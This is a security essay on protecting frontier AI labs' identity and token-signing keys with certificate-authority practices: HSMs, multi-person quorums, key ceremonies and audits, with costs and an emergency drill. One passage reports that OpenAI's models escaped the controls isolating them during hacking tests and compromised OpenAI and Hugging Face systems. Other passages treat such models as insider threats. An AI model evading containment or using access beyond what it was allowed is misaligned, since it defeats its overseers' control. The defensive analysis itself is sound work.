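A CA trusts a key because several people watched its creation, whereas Galluzzo and Regenscheid would rather that staff didn't handle keys at all. Their NIST draft recommended automating key generation, distribution and replacement, since software applies the same controls every time. When staff do handle keys manually, the draft recommended that two or more people act together, particularly for "long-lived or high-value keys".

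NIST is probably right to prefer automation in its draft for a key that changes every 90 days. Four ceremonies a year for each token-signing key would be tiresome, and tired people make mistakes or stop holding them. But one engineer who can change the automation may be able to make an extra copy of every future key. A second person is therefore still needed, to check changes to the software rather than to help handle each key. ISRG similarly requires a second person to review changes to its issuing systems.

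The final version also notes that AI agents increasingly use signed tokens to reach data and other systems, and it applies to those tokens too. It does not cover what agents should be allowed to reach, and NIST and CISA are still preparing guidance on that. In a company with thousands of agents, the same key signs tokens for both agents and staff unless the company separates the two.

### The arrangements beside CA practice

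Of the six points below, sign-in keys compare well with CA keys only on how long a key lasts, and even there SAML keys are an exception. Some of the other gaps are unavoidable, because a sign-in service can't run with an offline key. That doesn't explain the lack of a ceremony, a quorum for backups and a specific audit, since public issuing CAs also keep their keys online and have at least two of the three.

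| | Public root CA | Public issuing CA | Own server, software key | Own server, HSM | Hosted provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Usually, though the rules now demand only a separate network | No | No | No | No |
| Hardware | Validated, normally to FIPS level 3 | The same | None by default | Yes, at whatever level the company buys | HSMs for Entra's access tokens; not fully disclosed for Okta and Google |
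| Quorum | At least two people for backup and recovery, and often three or more to use the key | At least two people for backup and recovery; none for each signature | None; any of several administrators can copy the key | Optional, for settings and backups | Not disclosed |
| Ceremony | Script, witness or film, and an auditor's report | Script and witness recommended, and compulsory if an outside company runs the CA | None; the software makes the key | Only if the company chooses to hold one | Not disclosed |
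| Audit | Every year, with a public opinion | The same | Only if the company arranges it | Only if the company arranges it | SOC 2 and similar schemes, with few specific rules for these keys |
| Key lifetime | Around twenty years | A few years | One year in AD FS; in Keycloak, until somebody replaces it | As long as the company decides | About three months at Okta and no fixed period at Microsoft or Google; 3 to 10 years for SAML |

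## Which practices a frontier lab should adopt

The case for copying CAs at a frontier lab has four premises:

1. The lab's identity roots guard assets that a state would spend heavily to steal.
2. CA practices stop attacks that such a state would use.
3. The practices suit the lab's keys and accounts.
4. The lab can afford them.

Each premise is true of some identity roots but doubtful for others, so a lab should choose practices for each key separately instead of adopting all the CA rules.

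### What a state would gain

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers that a lab can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs who spend a few days and up to $1,000. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, SL4 the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, and SL5 the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an SL5 attacker comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

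A state might well spend that much. Thiergart and colleagues focus mainly on labs whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves, because a thief could use such a model to build better ones. A lab's methods are valuable too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a state that stole two years of methods could get the same results with an eighth of the hardware. Much of this knowledge is in code, documents and chat messages, which engineers usually reach through the same sign-in system as everything else.

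One objection is that a lab can protect its weights without relying on sign-in. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit connection. At SL4, RAND recommends that the lab limit the output of the weight store in hardware, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year, so a full copy would take twenty years. RAND advises labs to assume that a thief could use a compressed copy a tenth of the size, which would still take two years. The limit also applies to an intruder with a forged token, because the hardware enforces it without checking tokens.

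This is a good objection, and a lab that has to choose between an output limit and a key ceremony should probably install the limit. But the limit doesn't protect code and documents, which are much smaller than the weights. Labs also sometimes need to copy their full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copy. If these approvals rely on tokens, an intruder with the token-signing key can forge them.

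RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where "independent" means that each layer would hold even if all the others failed. If a lab's code reviews, copying approvals and log access all accept tokens from one identity provider, someone with that provider's signing key can defeat all three, so they count as one layer under RAND's definition. This is an inference from the definition, not something RAND says about identity providers, but it means that a lab can't reach the higher levels without either protecting its identity roots very well or making some of its layers independent of them.

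### Cheaper ways in

A state that can get in by calling the help desk doesn't need a signing key. RAND's list of attacks includes many simple ones. In 2022 an intruder got into Uber by tricking an employee into approving a login. The Lapsus$ group, some of whose members were teenagers, used similar methods against Microsoft, Nvidia, Samsung and Okta. At the password manager LastPass, an intruder recorded an employee's keystrokes on a home computer. Even a perfect key ceremony would not have stopped these intrusions, and it wouldn't stop someone who steals a logged-in engineer's session token.

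RAND advises labs to get the controls of one security level working well before they spend much on the next. At Security Level 2 (SL2), anyone who accesses the weights, or code that can access them, must log in with a hardware security key and do so again after a short time, such as 60 seconds, so a stolen session is of little use for reaching the weights. A lab that doesn't yet require this should do so before it buys a safe.

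Once a lab has closed the easy ways in, attackers have more reason to target its signing keys, since one key gives access to every account. State hackers have already used stolen signing keys in the SolarWinds and Storm-0558 intrusions.

Help-desk fraud can also give an intruder control of an identity root. If a help-desk employee can register a new security key for the administrator who controls the federation settings, an intruder who fools that employee can log in as the administrator and add a trusted signer. The employee's account therefore meets the definition of an identity root, although few companies would list it as one. A lab should remove the few administrators who control these settings from the ordinary help-desk process and require two colleagues who know the administrator to confirm a reset in person.

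Bribery is harder to deal with, but a quorum still protects against it much better than trusting any one insider does. The experts RAND consulted put a top-priority state operation's chance of bribing or persuading an insider at more than 80%, and an ordinary state operation's at 60 to 80%. These estimates are for a whole organisation, where the state needs only one willing person. If 100 people have useful access and the state has an 80% chance of finding at least one accomplice among them, each person's chance of being corrupt is only about 1.6%. With 3-of-5 control, the chance of a corrupt quorum is then about 1 in 25,000. The true risk is higher, because a state that learned the custodians' names would concentrate on those five.

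Some intruders will be AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's own models got around the controls that isolated them during internal tests of their hacking ability. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thiergart and colleagues count misbehaving models as a kind of insider threat but leave specific measures against them to later versions of their standard. Physical custody is an unusually good defence against such models, because a program can't take a smart card out of a safe and would have to deceive several people into removing it in front of a witness.

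### Busy keys and vendors' keys

Ceremonies suit keys that sign a few times a year, but an identity provider signs tokens many times a second. The lab can therefore hold the ceremony for an offline parent key that signs the list of token-signing keys, and protect those online keys the way CAs protect their issuing keys.

A lab that rents its sign-in service can't hold a key ceremony, because the key belongs to the vendor, such as Microsoft or Okta. The lab can ask the vendor who can export the key and write the answer into the contract, but it can't check the answer. RAND mentions a 2022 breach of Okta, through a contractor, that affected 366 companies. Okta later concluded that the intruders had reached only two customers' accounts, but the other 364 companies spent some weeks not knowing whether they were safe.

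At SL3, RAND allows no third-party service to access the weights. If the weight store accepts tokens from a hosted identity provider, anyone who can use the provider's signing key can get in, even though the provider doesn't have access in the ordinary sense. On a strict reading, a lab at SL3 therefore shouldn't let the provider's token alone open its weight store.

The lab can still use the vendor for everything else. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. The weight store could keep its own list of the public keys from these people's security keys, and release a copy only when two of them have signed the request with those security keys. An intruder with the vendor's signing key could still forge a token for each person, but couldn't produce their signatures. Whoever can edit the list becomes an identity root for the weight store, so changes to it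 should require a quorum. This arrangement is cheap, and it protects the lab even if the lab never learns how the vendor keeps its keys.

At SL5, engineers on the protected network couldn't reach a hosted identity provider, because Thiergart and colleagues prohibit any connection between that network and the outside world. The lab would presumably have to run its own identity server, and a company that installs one usually gets a software key that any of several administrators can copy. Without further precautions, a lab could move its weights to its safest network and protect them with a less secure key than before. CA practices are most clearly worth copying in this case, because the lab holds the key itself, the key protects the lab's most valuable asset, and no vendor is already securing it.

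### What the security frameworks ask for

RAND's benchmarks become stricter about credentials and keys at each level:

| Level | Credentials and approvals | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Single sign-on through a standard identity provider, with multi-factor login | At least 128-bit encryption of the weights |
| SL2 | Hardware security keys for sensitive work | 256-bit encryption, with the keys in a key management system |
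| SL3 | At least two people approve each change to sensitive code, with no way around the rule | Dedicated machines for the keys that protect the weights |
| SL4 | A delay, for example 24 hours, before a change to the weight interface takes effect | Random passwords and keys with at least 128 bits of entropy |
| SL5 | Nobody works with the system alone | No way to recover a lost key |

None of the five benchmarks includes a rule on who may hold, use or replace a token-signing key. RAND was aware of the danger, since its list of attacks includes forged authentication tokens and the theft of a CA's private key. It also used root CAs as a model, but for a different purpose. At SL5 it proposes storing the weights themselves in devices like HSMs, which would run the model without ever releasing the weights, and it considers this far more robust than its other proposals. (RAND asks for these devices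 to meet "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3. The standard has only four levels, so RAND probably meant the highest.)

Two of RAND's rules would work well for identity roots: the delay on changes at SL4 and the ban on key recovery at SL5. RAND introduced the delay because an intruder who had taken over several employees' laptops could otherwise propose and approve a malicious change overnight. A lab could apply the same delay to any new entry in its published key set. It could also follow the ban on recovery for token-signing keys at far less risk than for encryption keys. Data encrypted with a lost key are gone for good, but losing a signing key destroys no data, and the lab can create a new key and configure its applications to accept it.

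The draft by Thiergart and colleagues goes further than RAND on dual control. It requires two people to authorise sensitive operations, especially those involving the most capable models or the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one custodian with the highest internal clearance must take part in any operation on the weights. The lab can enforce this with split knowledge or an approval workflow. Split knowledge seems much safer, because an ordinary approval workflow identifies the approvers by their tokens.

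The draft requires FIPS 140-3 level 3 only for the devices that encrypt traffic between a lab's sites. It calls for at least two of these devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. The section on identification covers AI chips, which must prove their identity with keys built into the hardware. Version 0.1, published in March 2026, has no rule on the custody of an identity provider's keys.

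This gap probably results from the first draft's focus, not from a decision to leave the keys unprotected. Thiergart and colleagues concentrated on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and expect labs to take most other controls from existing government standards. Protecting identity keys didn't fit that focus, because a company can buy an HSM and a safe in a few weeks. A later version could easily include these keys by adopting NIST's 2023 control for identity providers and making its optional extension on keys compulsory. Until then, a lab could reasonably treat its token-signing key as one of the keys "protecting" its models, because that key determines who gets the decrypted weights.

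The SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft, says on its web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5. The group doesn't break this down by type of control, so its statement isn't evidence that labs are careless with signing keys in particular.

### What labs could disclose, and to whom

OpenAI lists weak access controls among the security problems that have persisted for decades, and it wants governments to require labs to secure the systems they control. This admission about the industry is welcome, but it doesn't reveal who could use OpenAI's own token-signing key. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the SL5 draft, so people at both companies know the arguments for dual control. Their names in the acknowledgements don't show what either company does, and the draft notes that these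 contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

A useful disclosure would fit on one page. A lab could state whether it or a vendor generates the key that opens its weight store, what hardware holds the key, how many people must act together to export it or add a new one, and when an outsider last checked these arrangements. Only the custodians' names and the location of the safes need to stay secret.

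Somebody also has to check that the page is true. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance among the priorities they considered. Several of the study's researchers work for Irregular, which sells such assessments to frontier labs and would gain business from the recommendation. They disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers look specifically for bias. A lab doesn't have to wait for an AI-specific protocol to audit its keys, because accountants can already use WebTrust.

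A harder problem is that nobody can punish a lab for a bad report the way Chrome punishes a CA. In Britain, for example, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed independent verification of safety claims and a "power to stop" among the gaps in regulation. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, describes work on best practice but states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Even the SL5 draft lets a lab's own security chief certify its buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

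Without a root programme, a lab will probably neglect some practices. A busy security team could skip the comparison of safe logs for a quarter, and then for a year. But some CA practices are enforced automatically. An HSM set to require three cards won't sign with two. If the signed key list expires on 1 July and the custodians haven't met, the weight store stops accepting logins that day, and somebody will notice. An executive could order the team to remove the expiry check, but that requires a code change, which a second engineer has to approve. Labs should therefore prefer practices that cause a visible failure when skipped, and use contracts with customers, insurers or assessors to support the ones that depend on diligence.

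### Verdicts for the four kinds of identity root

Verdicts in plain type in the table apply a CA/Browser Forum, WebTrust or NIST rule, or a recommendation in NIST's draft, to the kind of key it covers. Italics mark inferences that go beyond those texts. A "parent key" is an offline key that signs the published key set.

| Practice | Token-signing key | Internal root CA key | Keys and accounts that change the key set or federation settings | HSM administrators' credentials |
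|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline storage | *Reject* | *Adopt* | *Adopt for the parent key, reject for accounts* | *Adopt: keep the cards in safes* |
| Validated HSM | Adopt, *at level 3* | Adopt, at level 3 | *Adopt for the parent key; use hardware security keys for accounts* | *Adapt: use smart cards with PINs* |
| Quorum | Adapt: two people for manual handling, *and for HSM settings* | Adopt | *Adapt: require it to add a signer but not to remove one* | *Adopt* |
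| Ceremony | *Adapt: create a year's keys at once* | Adopt | *Adopt for the parent key, reject for accounts* | *Adapt: only to issue or replace cards* |
| Outside audit | *Adopt* | Adopt | *Adopt* | *Adopt* |

The lab should generate its token-signing keys inside an HSM and never export them, even for a backup. It can give a second HSM a different key and list both public keys, so that sign-in continues if one device fails. Attackers then have no backup to target, and the lab can ban key recovery because it doesn't need to restore a failed device's key. The lab should also use separate keys for staff and for AI agents, so that an agent that takes over the system that issues agent tokens can't use it to impersonate an engineer.

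None of these verdicts applies directly to a vendor's key, because the lab doesn't control it.

For its internal root CA, the lab can copy nearly everything that public CAs do, including the WebTrust audit. The main exception is publishing the audit report, because the lab's own board and assessors need to read the findings but browser makers don't.

For AI chips, part of the chain of trust starts outside the lab. Thiergart and colleagues want each chip's identity key to come from the factory, so the lab depends on the chip maker to protect its keys, just as it depends on a sign-in vendor. They suggest testing a sample of chips before accepting a delivery, which would catch a feature that doesn't work but wouldn't reveal whether someone else has a copy of the keys.

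A lab should first secure the keys and accounts that can change its signing settings, because an intruder who can add a signer doesn't need to steal an existing signer's key. No single account should be able to add a signer. A second person should have to approve each addition by a route that doesn't rely on a token, and the addition should take effect only after a day's delay. Removing a signer should need only one person and take effect at once, since a removal can't let an intruder in.

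These practices should also cover emergency accounts. RAND's experts were particularly worried about "break glass" access because it bypasses most other defences and is sometimes held by people in legal or administrative departments who know little about security. A lab could put the security key for an emergency account in one safe and its PIN in another, with different people in charge of each. It could also remove the account's power to add a signer, so that staff could use it to restart the sign-in system but not to redesign it.

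**HSM administrators' credentials** are suited to a quorum because administrators need them only a few times a year. The HSM should require several cards before anyone can change who may use a key, install firmware or load a key from elsewhere. A lab that lets one administrator set up the HSM alone loses much of the benefit of buying one.

### One lab's year

Suppose the company from earlier examples, with 5,000 staff and 300 applications, is a frontier lab. It rents a sign-in service for most of its applications. For its weight store and the four systems around it, the lab runs a second identity provider. Five custodians control that provider's parent key, and any three of them together can use it.

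A ceremony needs seven people: three custodians, an administrator who runs the machine, someone to open the safe, an internal witness and an outside witness. A six-hour ceremony therefore takes 42 person-hours. The lab wants a new token-signing key every month, which is well within NIST's 90-day limit for high-impact systems. Holding a ceremony for each key would take 504 person-hours a year.

One ceremony a year is enough if the lab prepares all twelve keys in advance:

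1. The identity provider's HSM generates a key for each month of the coming year.
2. The custodians use the parent key to sign twelve lists, each with a start date and an expiry date. Each list names one month's key and the next month's, to allow the usual overlap.
3. They sign an emergency list that names only a standby key in a second HSM. It has a higher version number than the other twelve, so an application that has accepted it will refuse them.
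4. During the year, the identity provider switches keys and publishes each list automatically.

If an intruder gets control of the HSM in March, tokens signed with June's key won't work that month, because applications won't yet accept a list that includes that key. But the intruder could keep those tokens for later, so the lab would have to hold an extra ceremony to replace all the remaining keys.

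The ceremony is only part of the work. These figures for the rest are guesses, but they give an idea of the scale:

| Task | People and time | Person-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Write the script, have it reviewed and test the equipment | 2 people for 16 hours | 32 |
| Hold the yearly ceremony | 7 people for 6 hours | 42 |
| Hold an emergency replacement drill | 9 people for 4 hours | 36 |
| Count the cards and check the seals every quarter | 2 people for 1 hour, four times | 8 |
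| Compare the HSM's logs with the identity provider's, and review who can change the settings | 1 person for 2 hours a week | 104 |
| Total | | 222 |

The weekly log review takes nearly half the time, though it is the item on the list least like a ceremony. If ceremonies were held monthly, the total would be at least 684 hours.

The yearly programme costs just under $60,000, at $200 an hour for staff and $15,000 for the outside witness. In the first year, the lab also has to buy four HSMs, which would cost $120,000 at $30,000 each. Adding the signature check to the five systems would cost another $120,000 if each one takes an engineer three weeks. The first-year total is about $300,000, which is less than half of one per cent of the $78 million that RAND cites as the cost of training GPT-4, a model from 2023.

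Even monthly ceremonies would take little staff time. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for a security team of at least 5% of headcount, or 250 people at this lab. Together they work about 450,000 hours a year, and monthly ceremonies would take 684 hours, equal to 0.15% of that. The better argument against monthly ceremonies is that people would stop taking them seriously. A custodian who attended all twelve would spend nine working days a year watching someone read out numbers, and after several months few people would still compare every digit.

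The costs in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study are much larger. They expect the measures for SL4 and SL5, such as shielded rooms and limits on researchers' travel, to change how a lab operates. A ceremony will add little to the burden on a lab that has accepted those measures. A lab at SL2 might find even $300,000 better spent on other things, and could begin with two-person approval for its settings accounts, which requires no hardware beyond the security keys it should already have.

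#### The outside witness

The witness could come from an accounting firm that already audits CAs or from a company that assesses AI labs. The accountant is more likely to know how people cheat at ceremonies, while the assessor is more likely to understand what the key gives access to. In the first year, the lab might invite one of each. A corrupt witness can't use the key, because witnesses don't hold a card. The lab should still choose the witness itself rather than let the team that runs the identity provider do so.

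At SL5 the parent key is a secret that belongs in the most protected area, where Thiergart and colleagues ban cameras and microphones. As written, the ban seems to rule out filming the ceremony. The lab could rely on an auditor in the room instead, as CAs may. An outside auditor without the top internal clearance would need a cleared escort throughout, and the escort shouldn't be one of the people the auditor has come to watch.

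#### The emergency drill

A quorum can slow the lab down when it most needs to act quickly. Suppose that on a holiday weekend each of five custodians has an independent 70% chance of reaching the site within four hours, and three are needed to use the parent key. The chance that enough of them arrive is 84%, so about one time in six the lab couldn't use the key in that time. With seven custodians and the same threshold of three, the chance rises to 97%, but the risk of corruption is slightly higher.

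But the lab doesn't need the custodians to stop a theft. If 13 minutes is enough to copy the weights, waiting four hours for the custodians to gather would be far too late. The engineer on duty should be able to act alone and disconnect the weight store at once. They can then publish the emergency list, which the custodians have already signed, and bring the five systems back with the standby key. The custodians have to meet only to sign new lists, which can wait until Tuesday.

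A lab can rely on an emergency switch to its standby key only if it has rehearsed the switch. In the drill, two identity engineers, five application engineers and a security manager publish the emergency list while the outside witness keeps time. They check that each system accepts the standby key and refuses the old one. In the first drill, they will probably find at least one system that stores the old list for a week or ignores expiry dates, and the lab can fix it before an intruder exploits it.

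The best time for the drill is the day before the yearly ceremony. Once the systems have accepted the emergency list, they will reject the ordinary lists, which have lower version numbers, so the custodians will need to sign a new set at the ceremony. With this timing, the drill doesn't test how quickly the custodians can gather. The lab can check that by telephoning all five one evening without warning and asking where they are. If fewer than three could arrive by morning, the lab should appoint two more.
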